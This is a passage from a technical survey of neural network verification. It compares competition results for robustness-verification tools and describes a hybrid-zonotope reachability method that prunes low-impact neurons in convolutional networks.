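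The competition also included SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool. It runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. Each cell in the next table gives the number of proofs of safety, then the number of violations found:

| Benchmark | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | NNV | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 / 33 | 125 / 33 | 93 / 12 | 0 / 33 |
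| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 / 38 | 139 / 39 | 80 / 10 | 0 / 35 |
| Robustly trained networks | 60 | 27 / 11 | 22 / 11 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 11 |
| SoundnessBench | 60 | 14 / 45 | 14 / 39 | – | 11 / 0 |

On the first three benchmarks, SuperSimple found almost as many violations as the best tools but proved no problems safe, while α,β-CROWN proved 293 safe. The extra computation in the leading tools therefore mainly produced proofs. This weakens the case for the fast method of Yang and colleagues, which can only find violations.

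Results on SoundnessBench show that searching branches can find violations that a gradient attack misses, at least when they were hidden on purpose. The benchmark includes violations designed to be hard for PGD to find. SuperSimple found none of them, whereas α,β-CROWN found 45, although it also gave one wrong answer.

Relaxation also works on very large networks if the problems are suitable. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems for VGG16, a network that Yang and colleagues could only attack. Vibecheck proved 16 of them, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved 15.

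### Removing neurons from convolutional networks

*Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) may describe the method closest to the shortcut of Yang and colleagues. This method also removes unimportant neurons, but it adds an error term that covers whatever those neurons could have contributed.

A hybrid zonotope is the set of points

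c + G₁ξ + G₂s,

where c is a fixed centre, G₁ and G₂ are matrices, each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1, and each entry of s is either −1 or 1. Linear equations may link ξ and s. The two-valued variables have the same role as the switches in a MILP. They let one formula describe many pieces, such as the small triangle with two spikes from the first section.

Zhang and Xu first rewrite the convolution and pooling layers as fully connected ones. They then give neuron j the score

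(Σₜ |Wⱼₜ|) × (width of j's output range),

summed over all the neurons t in the next layer. This is close to Huang's rule, except that it covers all the targets together. The method removes every neuron whose score is at most a chosen limit ρ. It replaces the neuron's output with an interval and adds the resulting error to the next layer. The total width of the errors added to that layer is at most ρ times the number of removed neurons. For a given number of removed neurons, removing those with the lowest scores minimises this total.

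The final set contains every reachable output, so it can prove safety. With ρ = 0 and exact ReLUs, the result is exact. In the two-neuron network, the second neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5. Replacing it with this interval and treating the first neuron exactly gives a minimum of −1. The analysis would return "unknown", and the user would have to test the suspicious corner.

The score also accounts for neurons that the changed pixels do not affect. Their output range has zero width, so the method can remove them without adding error.

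On a CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 neurons, Zhang and Xu changed every pixel by up to 0.001 or 0.01. The method kept 3,295 neurons at 0.001 and 3,812 at 0.01, reductions of about 95% and 94%. At 0.01 it kept 269 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, although Zhang and Xu describe a 90% reduction in each layer. Reducing the network and computing the reachable set together took an average of 3.19 seconds.

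Zhang and Xu do not report how many CIFAR-10 images the method proved safe or how large the error terms became, so the CIFAR-10 results show speed but not accuracy. They measured accuracy on two networks for handwritten digits, using 1,000 images with some of the bright pixels free to vary. At the largest perturbation, the method proved 69.2% of the images safe on the smaller network and 68.8% on the larger one. α-CROWN, which computes linear bounds but never splits, proved 67.9% and 66.7% safe in a third to a fifth of the time. They did not compare their method with α,β-CROWN, which can use the time it saves on bounds to split neurons.
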